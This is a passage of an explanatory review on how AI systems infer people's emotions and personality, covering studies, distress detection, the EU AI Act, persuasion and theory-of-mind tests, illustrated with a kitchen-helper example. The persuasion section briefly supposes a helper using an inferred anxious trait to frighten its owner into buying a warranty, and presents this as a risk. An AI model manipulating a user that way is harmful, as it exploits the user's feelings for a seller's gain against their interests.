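Houlihan and colleagues set out to explain what observers predict, so the high agreement doesn't show that the players felt the predicted emotions. They cite an earlier study of real feelings, which used people's ratings of 25 appraisals to classify 6,000 real events by emotion. Out of 14 possible emotions, it picked the one the person had reported 51% of the time, far more often than guessing would.

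#### From a broken omelette to a feeling and back

The helper can use its earlier estimates in the same way. When the eggs broke up in the pan, it estimated a 55% probability that the cook had wanted an omelette. If a cook who wanted an omelette would be upset 80% of the time, and one who wanted scrambled eggs 5% of the time, the probability that the cook is upset is 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 46%.

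If the cook groans, and the helper takes this as a certain sign that the cook is upset, it can also use the emotion to infer the cook's goal. The probability that the cook wanted an omelette rises from 55% to 95%. An emotion can therefore be better evidence of a goal than an action is.

#### Combining the face with the situation

Faces and situations sometimes conflict. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* gives the example of a friend who has just lost his job and is smiling. Ong's group proposed a formula for combining the two, which *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* writes as:

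P(e | s, f) ∝ P(e | s) × P(e | f) / P(e)

Here e is the emotion, s the situation and f the face. Dividing by P(e), the probability of the emotion before either cue is observed, avoids counting this prior twice.

Suppose the cook finds no eggs, which would irritate them 60% of the time. A scowl alone raised the probability of irritation from 10% to 25%. For irritation, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.25 / 0.1 = 1.5. For no irritation, it gives 0.4 × 0.75 / 0.9 = 0.33. Dividing 1.5 by the total of 1.83 gives an 82% probability of irritation. If the cook doesn't scowl, the probability is still 54%. In this example, the lack of eggs is stronger evidence of irritation than the cook's expression.

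The formula describes how someone should combine the cues if each contributes separately. Real observers combine them this way only to a limited extent, and some do so more than others, as the title of the second paper indicates.

### The same face from three points of view

Han, Hoegen and colleagues (2025), in *How Expression, Context and Perspective Determine Judgments of Emotion*, studied real feelings in a version of the same game, a form of the prisoner's dilemma. Pairs of players in separate rooms could see but not hear each other. In each of ten rounds, each player chose to split or steal ten lottery tickets. If both split, they got five each. If only one stole, that player got all ten, and if both stole, they got one each.

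Afterwards, the 100 players watched five-second clips of their own and their partner's reactions, and rated how positive or negative each person's emotion had been. Software measured the facial movements in the 907 usable clips. In a second study, ten outsiders who knew the rules and what had happened in the round rated each of 400 clips.

Partners' ratings had a correlation of only 0.40 with the players' own. The meaning of a smile also depended on who was judging it:

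| Who rated the emotion | Correlation between smiling and a positive rating |
|---|---|
| The player | 0.15 |
| The partner | 0.21 |
| Outsiders | 0.51 |

A correlation of 0.15 means that smiling accounted for about 2% of the variation in how players said they felt. Partners took a smile as a sign of pleasure when the player had won tickets, but mostly ignored it when the player had been the victim of a theft. The smile and the result of the round were each related to the players' own ratings, but the link between smiling and feeling did not depend on the result.

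Outsiders also overestimated how happy players were after stealing and underestimated how happy they were after sharing, compared with the players' own reports. They seem to have assumed that more tickets meant more happiness.

The comparison is slightly uneven. Averaging ten outsiders' ratings removes a lot of noise, which raises their correlation. The researchers also asked outsiders what emotion the player "was expressing", while players and partners rated the emotion itself, so outsiders had more reason to concentrate on the face. In a third study, of 100 very expressive clips from another group of players, outsiders did interpret smiles in light of the result. But a helper trained to read faces on outsiders' labels will probably give smiles more weight than its partner's feelings justify.

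### What authors say and what readers see

The same gap appears in writing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to upload posts they had written in the past year and choose, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral", every emotion each post expressed. This produced 729 posts, more than half with images.

Six people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. Five LLMs from 2023 and 2024 also labelled the posts: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

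The researchers scored everyone against the authors' own labels. Precision is the share of a reader's labels that the author also chose, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the reader found. F1 combines the two into a score from 0 to 1, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all the emotions, so rare emotions count as much as common ones.

| Readers | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
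|---|---|---|---|
| People who shared the author's demographics | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Other people | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| LLMs | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The LLMs did best because they found more of the authors' emotions, though their labels were no more likely to be right than those of the first group of readers. That group also matched or beat the LLMs on grief, sadness and curiosity. Telling the LLMs the author's age, gender and race made a statistically significant but tiny difference.

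Readers identified an author's emotions well when the post contained words such as "happy" or "thank you", but badly when the emotion depended on something outside the text. One author used a smiley face in a post introducing a pet dove called Toki and chose love, excitement and optimism. A stranger could hardly have guessed all three. Reddit comments were difficult to interpret without the surrounding conversation, and some authors chose "neutral" for posts that looked emotional.

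#### Newer models

Sun and colleagues' accounts of emotional events allow a similar comparison with models from late 2025 and early 2026. For 500 of the accounts, five other people read each one and chose the emotions they thought the writer had felt. The table gives the F1 score averaged over accounts, which isn't comparable with Li and colleagues' macro F1.

| Who judged | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
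|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

Both models identified negative emotions better than human readers did, but were worse at positive ones, tending to miss hope, gratitude and inspiration. On macro F1, though, the models matched or slightly outperformed the readers even on positive emotions, so the human advantage there depends on the metric. The models were also better at estimating how strong a feeling had been.

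The most useful result for a designer was that both models made smaller errors about the strength of a writer's feelings when given the writer's own ratings of the event on 22 appraisals, such as how much control they had over it. When the models instead used their own written accounts of the writer's appraisals, their scores for negative emotions fell by 0.10 for GPT-5.2 and 0.06 for Claude. Sun and colleagues noticed that these accounts often used exaggerated emotional language. A helper that isn't sure why the cook is upset will therefore probably learn more from asking one question, such as "Did you need that for tonight?", than from further thought.

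### Emotional-intelligence tests

LLMs look far more capable on tests of emotional intelligence. In a typical question, the test-taker reads about a situation and says what the person in it probably feels or what would help. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues reported that six LLMs averaged 81% on five such tests, while the people in the original studies averaged 56%.

These tests instead measure whether a model knows what people typically feel in a given situation. The people in the questions are usually invented, so they can't report how they feel, and the correct answers come from experts, a theory of emotion or agreement among many respondents. An assistant needs to know what people typically feel, but its own partner may feel differently.

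LLMs still show weaknesses on harder tests of this kind. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026) tests them on 1,000 sentences that describe situations without naming a feeling, using answers that human annotators agreed on. Of seven LLMs, GPT-5.5 scored highest, with a macro F1 of 67 out of 100. It identified 96% of the cases of relief, but only 42% of its "relief" answers were right. It identified just 20% of the cases of joy, mostly because it mistook joy for relief. People have similar trouble. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), annotators often disagreed with customers' own labels for gratitude, joy and relief.

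Models also do worse when people conceal what they feel. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), GPT-5 scored 67 on apparent emotions and 58 on hidden ones in Chinese, and only 32 on hidden ones in English. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without explaining why, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models thought the colleague felt hurt, but the test's answer was dissatisfaction. A helper that makes this mistake will comfort a partner who wanted it to stop criticising their work.

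### When the person's own report is wrong

All the comparisons with authors and players assume that people know what they feel and say so. Li and colleagues found some authors' labels implausible but kept them because no outsider can verify what someone felt. The authors were also labelling posts up to a year old, and they were asked which emotion the post expressed, which may not have been the one they felt.

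Shu, Joshi and colleagues tested this objection more directly in *Fluent but Unfeeling*. They took about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people had named their own feelings, hid the emotion words, and asked language models to fill them in. GPT-4o chose the exact word 31% of the time, or 36% after seeing similar examples. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model built to fill gaps in text, scored 32%, so the task partly measures skill at guessing someone's wording.

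Three emotion experts then read 213 posts for which the author's word and GPT-4o's differed in meaning. For each post, they chose the word that fitted better without knowing who had chosen it. A majority preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89.

This shows that a model's answer can differ from a self-report without being an obvious mistake. It doesn't show that the people who wrote the posts were wrong. The experts had only the post to go on, so they could prefer a plausible word to the true one, and they often disagreed with each other.

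Errors in self-reports also limit how well a system can score. Suppose cooks correctly report whether they are irritated 85% of the time. A helper that judges their irritation correctly 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, will agree with their reports 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of the time, and even a perfect helper would agree only 85% of the time.

Bias can also make a person's report and the helper's inference agree when both are wrong. A cook who burns a pan may say they were irritated because people usually are, and the helper may infer irritation for the same reason, even if the cook was too tired to care. Asking at different times and in different ways can reveal some of these errors.

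Despite these problems, self-report remains the best standard available for how a person feels. Alternatives such as outsiders' labels and experts' opinions come from people with less information. A sensible agent treats the report as strong but fallible evidence, and doesn't dispute it when a cook says they're fine.

### Detecting distress

Developers of chat assistants have a pressing reason to infer emotion, because some users are in danger and don't say so. Serious distress is rare in any large group of users, which makes it difficult to infer.

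Suppose a detector checks the messages of 1,000 people, 20 of whom are distressed. It flags 80% of the distressed people (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90% of the others (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not distressed | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags (14%) are correct. A flag still raises the probability of distress from 2% to 14%, which is enough to justify a kind question but far too little to justify calling the police.

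Asking people how they are can also make the agent's flags more accurate. Suppose the agent asks everyone it has flagged, and 75% of the distressed people and 5% of the others say they are struggling. That is 12 distressed people and about five others, so 71% of those who say they are struggling are distressed. But the agent has now found only 12 of the original 20 distressed people.

Such cases are rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so the first figure meant more than a million people a week. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its estimates considerably, and that it had to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

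At a rate of 0.15%, the detector in the example would do much worse. Among 10,000 people, it would correctly flag 12 of the 15 at risk and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. For half of its flags to be right, its specificity would have to be about 99.9%.

Anthropic's published figures measure how its models respond. In December 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of longer test conversations. The lower figure is probably more relevant, since a worrying conversation often starts with something ordinary. Neither company's figures measure how many distressed users its detectors miss, because that would require knowing how the users who were never flagged felt.

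### The EU's limits on emotion inference

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The reasons given in the Act's preamble include the systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett's review found in the evidence on faces.

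According to guidelines the European Commission published in February 2025, the ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, which include faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm. It doesn't cover an employer's software that judges mood only from the wording of emails, although data protection and employment law may still restrict it. Under the Act, pain and tiredness are not emotions, so the ban also doesn't cover a system that detects drowsy drivers. Courts could interpret the law differently from the Commission.

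Outside work and education, the Act generally permits emotion recognition from biometric data but classes it as high-risk and requires anyone who uses it to inform the people exposed to it. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

The kitchen helper could therefore watch its owner's face for irritation at home, subject to those rules. If a restaurant bought the same helper, the ban would cover using it to track the chef's mood from the chef's face or tone of voice. The helper could still respond when the chef says "I'm sick of this pan."

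## Modelling a partner's personality

A cook who snaps at the helper once may have had a bad day. If the cook snaps most evenings, and at colleagues and shop assistants too, the cause may be a personality trait. By estimating the cook's traits, the helper could better guess how the cook will react to something new, such as a power cut halfway through a roast.

### The Big Five

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits, known as the Big Five. They found these by asking people to rate themselves and others on many adjectives, then looking for adjectives whose ratings were correlated. Each trait is a scale from low to high, and most people score near the middle.

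| Trait | What high scorers tend to be like | A statement from a questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curious, imaginative, willing to try new things | "You have a vivid imagination" |
| Conscientiousness | Organised, responsible, attentive to detail | "You get chores done right away" |
| Extraversion | Outgoing, sociable, energetic | "You are the life of the party" |
| Agreeableness | Kind, cooperative | "You sympathize with others' feelings" |
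| Neuroticism | Anxious, easily upset | "You have frequent mood swings" |

The descriptions largely follow *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*. The statements come from a 20-item questionnaire that Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used in *From Five Dimensions to Many*.

People answering such a questionnaire rate how far they agree with each statement, usually from 1 to 5. The Facebook users in *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* answered between 20 and 100 questions. Some statements count in reverse. If a cook gives 4 to "I get chores done right away" and 2 to "I often forget to put things back", the 2 becomes 6 − 2 = 4, and the cook's average for conscientiousness is 4. That score means little without other people's scores to compare it with.

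### Why short questionnaires limit every result

A questionnaire is reliable if it would put people in much the same order when they took it again. Researchers often estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the answers about one trait agree with each other. If a trait has k statements, and any two of them have an average correlation of c, then:

alpha = k × c / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

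If statements correlate at 0.3 with each other, alpha is 0.46 for two statements and 0.84 for twelve, because misreading one statement matters less among twelve. Real questionnaires behave similarly. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire with two statements per trait, and alpha ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. *From direct scoring to cue integration* (Yang and Li, 2026) used a questionnaire with twelve per trait, and alpha ranged from 0.82 to 0.89.

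Low reliability caps the correlation that any other measure can have with the questionnaire:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the estimate)

If a helper knew everyone's openness perfectly, its estimates would still have a correlation of only √0.43 = 0.66 with the two-statement measure. If its estimates had a reliability of 0.70, the highest possible correlation would be √(0.43 × 0.70) = 0.55. The true limits are probably somewhat higher, because alpha tends to understate the reliability of a very short scale whose statements cover different sides of a trait.

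### What a correlation means for one person

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. *Toward Psychoinformatics* gives the example of a correlation of 0.40, which means 16% shared variation. A helper with one partner needs a more practical measure, such as how often its estimate would put a person on the correct side of the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, that proportion is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation.

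| Correlation | Correct side of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.27 | 59% |
| 0.40 | 63% |
| 0.56 | 69% |
| 0.72 | 76% |

Suppose the helper's estimate of the cook's conscientiousness is one standard deviation above average, higher than 84% of people. With a correlation of 0.40, the best guess for the cook's questionnaire score is only 0.4 standard deviations above average, and the actual score has a one-in-three chance of being below average. The range of plausible scores is just 8% narrower than if the helper had known nothing. A profile entry of "conscientious" with no uncertainty attached would be badly misleading.

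### From Facebook likes to language models

Early attempts to infer personality used people's online activity. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues studied over 58,000 Facebook users and predicted their Big Five personality traits from the pages they had liked, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.43. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and David Stillwell published a study of 86,220 volunteers who had answered a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from the volunteers' likes correlated with their questionnaire scores at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.49 for ratings by their Facebook friends.

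Phone use can also predict some personality traits. In a 2020 study, Clemens Stachl and colleagues recorded 30 days of phone use by 624 volunteers, including their calls, music, apps and movements. For the traits they could predict, the median correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.37. They could not predict agreeableness, perhaps because phone logs record that someone made a call but not how kindly they spoke.

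All these systems had to learn from people who had both left traces and answered a questionnaire, but an LLM can try to infer personality without such training. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave Facebook posts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, also found a moderate ability to infer traits from writing, but the model was poor at recognising when a text was too unrepresentative to support an inference.

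### Two studies of speech

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, reported much more encouraging results. Some participants said whatever came into their heads, and others kept short video diaries. Seven commercial LLMs then scored each person's traits from the transcripts. The scores agreed with self-ratings at least as well as established benchmarks, including the agreement between self-ratings and ratings by others. Averaging the seven models' scores worked best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes.

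*Say what's on your mind*, a University of Michigan article about the study, suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. The comparison is with typical figures from other research. As the article explains, the researchers did not test the models against friends or family.

In a related study, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) used diaries from 108 people in the same sample to score psychological problems, such as negative emotion and poor impulse control, instead of the Big Five. The scores had an average correlation of 0.42 with people's own daily ratings, close to the 0.43 to 0.45 usually found between people's ratings of their own problems and ratings by others. Their average correlation with a questionnaire completed before the diaries began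 was only 0.28.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, found much weaker agreement. They had four LLMs infer personality from interviews with 518 people about recent events and stressful experiences. The highest correlation with self-ratings was 0.27, for the single statement "tends to be lazy". For a whole trait, the highest was 0.25, for conscientiousness.

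#### Why the results differ

The short questionnaire used in the 2025 interview study, with two statements per trait, explains little of the gap. Correcting the correlation of 0.25 for the questionnaire's unreliability raises it only to 0.25 / √0.69 = 0.30. Yang and Li recorded 374 people describing which characters in a picture they resembled, liked and disliked. They used a far more reliable questionnaire, but their best method's average correlation was still 0.26.

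The researchers in the interview study had also removed punctuation and common words from the transcripts. Lists of common words usually include "not", so removing them can reverse a sentence's meaning, turning "I'm not nervous" into "nervous". But when Zhu and colleagues returned to the same interviews in 2026, they kept the conversations in their original form, and GPT-5 mini's correlation was still at most 0.16.

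The choice of models may matter more. The interview study used relatively small models and scored each separately, whereas Wright's team averaged the results of seven models, which cancels some of their errors. The 2026 follow-up also prompted a small model, so it doesn't rule out this possibility.

Another likely reason is that the diaries covered more of people's lives. In the sample that Ringwald and colleagues used, people recorded about 15 diaries of 120 words each, or 1,800 words in total. The interviews were longer, at about 2,955 words, but each took place in one sitting. A model gave one interviewee 4.5 out of 5 for extraversion after a week full of recruitment events and group activities, but their own score was 2. Fifteen diaries make it easier to tell whether someone is usually sociable or has just had a sociable week.

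A helper can't detect such errors by running the same model again. In the interview study, GPT-4.1 mini's trait scores barely changed between runs, even though they agreed poorly with people's own scores. The models also gave far too many people high scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness, so a helper with this bias would predict that almost every cook is kind and organised.

#### What training adds

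Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini on some of the interviews together with the speakers' questionnaire scores. On the remaining interviews, the correlation between its predictions and the questionnaire scores reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. It did moderately well on neuroticism, at about 0.4, but could not predict openness at all.

These figures are impressive, but they come from a single test set of about 100 people. The interviews also came from five groups, including firefighters, students and people with multiple sclerosis, and the questions differed between groups. If one group scored higher on conscientiousness than another, a model could do well partly by identifying which group a person belonged to. A helper that works only with home cooks would lose that advantage. Testing the model on a group it hadn't trained on would show how much the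 result depends on identifying the group.

As with emotions, training also works better when the target is an observer's judgement than when it is the person's view of themselves. According to *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, models trained to predict direct evaluations of people's written answers reached an average correlation of 0.83.

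### Finding out through conversation

A helper could also guide the conversation towards personality. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold 20 short chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then answer a 50-item questionnaire. The model asked about recent events and ordinary preferences, such as whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day, and avoided direct questions such as "Are you organized?" People therefore directly reported what they did and liked, and a separate LLM inferred their traits from those reports.

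| Trait | Correlation with the questionnaire | Correct side of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.46 | 65% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 64% |
| Extraversion | 0.58 | 70% |
| Agreeableness | 0.38 | 62% |
| Neuroticism | 0.44 | 65% |

These correlations are higher than most of those from text that people produced for other reasons, which suggests that good questions help. But with 33 people, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.42 runs from about 0.09 to 0.67, so the study can't show that chatting works better than listening, or better for one trait than another.

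Participants rated the profiles from the chats and from the questionnaire as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. This is weak evidence for either method. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, telling each of them it was individual, and they rated its accuracy 4.3 out of 5 on average.

A 50-item questionnaire takes a few minutes, so a helper that needs to know the cook's traits can ask the cook to complete one. Inferring the traits from twenty chats makes sense mainly if the cook enjoys the chats or would have had them anyway.

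### Extrapolating from a few answers

An agent can use a partner's answers to a questionnaire to predict other things about them. Liu and colleagues tested this with data from 816 people in China. They gave LLMs each person's 20 answers to a Big Five questionnaire and asked the models to answer as that person would on nine other questionnaires, which covered topics such as stress, coping, resilience and attitudes to risk.

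The models' predictions closely reproduced the correlations between psychological scales in people's real answers, with an R² above 0.89 between the two sets of correlations. But an agent with one partner needs accurate predictions about that person, and these were much less accurate. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.44 across five models, enough to put someone on the correct side of the average 62% to 65% of the time.

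The models also made people look more consistent than they are. With Gemini 2.5, the correlations between scales were about 1.42 times as strong as in the human data, so a real correlation of 0.40 would become roughly 0.57. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models filter out the noise in human answers. But careless answering seems to explain only a small part of the difference, because correlations among the most attentive participants were 1.08 times as strong as in the whole group. A simple linear regression exaggerated the correlations too. Any method that predicts everything from the same 20 answers leaves out whatever those answers don't cover, including much of what makes a person unusual.

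Like Grundy, the 1979 librarian program, an LLM may infer a whole character from a few words. If the cook says they worry a lot, it may infer that they also dislike uncertainty, recover slowly from setbacks and overestimate risks. All three guesses are based on one answer, so a helper that counts them as separate evidence will become too confident, just as it would by counting "soup" twice.

### Whose description is right?

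Nearly all of these studies use people's descriptions of themselves as the ground truth. Zhu and colleagues point out that these descriptions partly reflect self-image, so a model that predicts them isn't measuring personality directly. People may want to look good, and they also compare themselves with those around them. For example, a cook who works among professional chefs may rate themselves as disorganised even if they are tidier than almost all their neighbours.

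Friends and relatives see things that people miss or won't admit about themselves. In a 2010 study, Simine Vazire compared self-ratings and friends' ratings with people's behaviour and test results. People were better than their friends at judging their own anxiety, which others can't easily see, but friends were better at judging intelligence and creativity, where people's wish to think well of themselves biases self-ratings.

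Friends' ratings can also predict how long people live. In 2015 Joshua Jackson and colleagues reported on 600 people whose friends had rated their personalities in the 1930s. Men whose friends had rated them as conscientious and open lived longer, as did women whose friends had rated them as agreeable and emotionally stable. Friends' ratings predicted length of life better than people's ratings of themselves did.

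Acquaintances' reports can be incomplete too. A colleague may never have seen the cook at home, and a close friend may be too loyal to mention a bad temper. Several raters who know the cook from different settings are better than one, because their separate errors partly cancel out. A household helper would need the cook's permission before asking anyone, and many cooks would reasonably refuse.

An agent that only listens is limited by what people choose to talk about. In the diary study, Ringwald and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own antagonism, a tendency towards hostile or selfish behaviour, reflected more immoral and impulsive behaviour than the LLMs' ratings did. Their explanation is that people don't bring up such behaviour when they talk about their day but will disclose it when asked.

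### What a trait estimate adds

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that personality measures rarely correlated above about 0.30 with what people did in a particular situation. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that traits predict behaviour much better when researchers average the behaviour over many occasions. Knowing that the cook is conscientious may therefore help a helper predict how tidy the kitchen will be over a year, but help very little in predicting whether the cook will wash the pan tonight.

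Asking a partner about their plans is usually a better way to predict what they will do tonight than measuring their personality. In 2001, Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner reviewed 185 studies and found an average correlation of 0.47 between people's intention to do something and whether they did it. If the cook says "I'll wash up after the film", that is better evidence of what the cook will do than a personality score.

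Past behaviour also makes a trait estimate less useful. Suppose half of all cooks are tidy and wash up on 80% of evenings, while the rest do so on 30%. With no other information, the helper gives a new cook a 55% chance of washing up. If a conscientiousness estimate that is right 63% of the time classifies the cook as tidy, the probability rises to 0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.3, or about 62%.

The helper then watches the cook wash up on eight of ten evenings. With or without the trait estimate, it now puts the chance of the cook washing up at 80%. The estimate was most useful on the first evening, but that was also when the helper had had the least chance to form one. It could still help in situations that the cook's past behaviour doesn't cover, such as the power cut.

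### Does adapting to personality help?

A helper might chat more with an extraverted cook and give an anxious one more reassurance. To show that this matching helps, researchers need to test both styles with both kinds of people, because if everyone prefers the same style, the helper doesn't need a personality model.

Even if each kind of person prefers a different style, a weak estimate may not be worth using. Suppose 70% of cooks want a quiet helper and 30% want a chatty one, and the helper classifies cooks in each group correctly 63% of the time. If the helper estimates that a cook is in the chatty group, the probability that they want chat is 0.3 × 0.63 / (0.3 × 0.63 + 0.7 × 0.37) = 42%. The helper should stay quiet whatever the estimate is, so the estimate has no value here. Asking "Do you like to chat while you cook?" would be far more useful.

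Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people prefer a machine whose personality matches their own. In 1995 Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people preferred a computer whose text matched their own dominant or submissive manner. In 2006 Kwan Min Lee and colleagues found that extraverts preferred an introverted robot dog and introverts preferred an extraverted one.

Results from recent work with LLMs are also mixed. In 2025 Harang Ju and Sinan Aral reported an experiment in which more than 2,000 people made advertisements, some with another person and some with an AI agent whose personality the researchers varied at random. Conscientious people produced better images with an agent prompted to be high in openness. Extraverted people produced worse text and images with an agent prompted to be conscientious. This is good evidence that an agent's manner can affect the work.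 But five human traits and five agent traits make 25 possible pairings, and some will look helpful or harmful by chance, so designers should wait for other teams to replicate a result before using it in a product.

### Persuasion

The same estimate could help an agent change the cook's mind. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported field experiments with Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. Advertisements matched to people's extraversion or openness, as inferred from their likes, drew up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. Dean Eckles and two other researchers objected that Facebook's software helps decide who sees each advertisement, so the people who saw the matched versions may have been more likely to buy in the first place.

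Later experiments controlled which messages each person saw. In 2024, Matz's group found that messages ChatGPT had written to suit a person's psychological profile were more persuasive than unpersonalised ones, in studies with a total of 1,788 participants. In the same year, Almog Simchon and colleagues found that political advertisements were more persuasive when matched to people's personalities.

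Larger experiments suggest that personalisation in general adds little to persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested political messages by GPT-4 on 8,587 people in 2024. The messages were persuasive, but tailoring them to the reader's background and politics made no significant difference. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues reported on conversations about political issues between nearly 77,000 people and 19 LLMs. Personalising the arguments shifted people's views by less than one additional percentage point, while training the models to persuade and prompting them to use plenty of facts had much larger effects.

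Francesco Salvi and colleagues found a bigger effect in 2025, when 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it knew details such as the participant's age, education and politics, but not significantly more persuasive without them. None of these three studies used personality scores, so they are only indirect evidence about personality. They show that an LLM can be persuasive without knowing anything about the listener's character.

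Tailoring a persuasive message to an inferred trait should also work less well than tailoring it to the person's questionnaire answers. Suppose a message gains 1 point when it matches the person's side of the average and loses 1 point when it doesn't. With a correlation of 0.40, the message matches 63% of the time, so the average gain is 0.63 − 0.37 = 0.26 points, about a quarter of the 1 point that perfect knowledge would give.

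A small advantage can still matter, because one percentage point across a million users is 10,000 people. A helper that talks to the same cook every day can also learn which appeals work without explicitly estimating a personality trait. If the helper's manufacturer also sells extended warranties, it could use an estimate that the cook is anxious to reassure them about the oven or to frighten them into buying a warranty. A designer who stores such an estimate should let the cook see and delete it, and should keep it away from any part of the system that sells things.

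## Testing whether a partner model is accurate and useful

An assessor has to ask whether the agent answers questions about minds correctly, whether its model of its particular partner is correct and calibrated, and whether that model improves their work together. A good result on one of these is only weak evidence about the others. An agent may pass a false-belief test, by predicting where Maxi will look for chocolate that was moved while he was away, and still be wrong about what its partner is cooking tonight. Even if it knows the dish, it may not help, for example because it gets out the wrong pan.

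### The dispute over false-belief tests

In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that LLMs were starting to pass false-belief tests. The version of the study published in 2024 used 40 tasks, each made up of eight short stories, including some in which the character's belief was true. To pass a task, a model had to get all eight stories right. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, and the oldest models passed none.

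Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 that small changes to the stories made GPT-3.5 fail. In one standard story, a bag of popcorn has a label that says "chocolate", and Sam, who has never seen the bag, reads the label. Sam should believe that the bag contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam would believe this, although Sam could now see the popcorn. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score, because a model can achieve one by recognising a familiar type of story.

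In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave LLMs and people a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony, hints and stories about odd behaviour, but worse at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful because they don't know a relevant fact. Saad and colleagues point out that Strachan's team also found that people fail some of the altered false-belief stories, so failing one doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability people have.

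Scores alone can't settle part of this dispute because, as with Sarah the chimpanzee and ToMnet, a right answer may come from a learned pattern instead of a model of someone's mind. It is more useful for a designer to know whether the answers stay right when the situation changes.

### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday life. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which can give the answer away. Each comes with three questions:

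- Is Mary likely to know about the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows six of the 21 models.

| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
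| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Guessing would score far above 10%, so the models were consistently using information that the character didn't have. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake. Three-year-olds make the same mistake about the chocolate. In the kitchen, a helper that made this mistake would correctly say that the cook doesn't know the eggs have run out, but then predict that the cook will go out and buy some.

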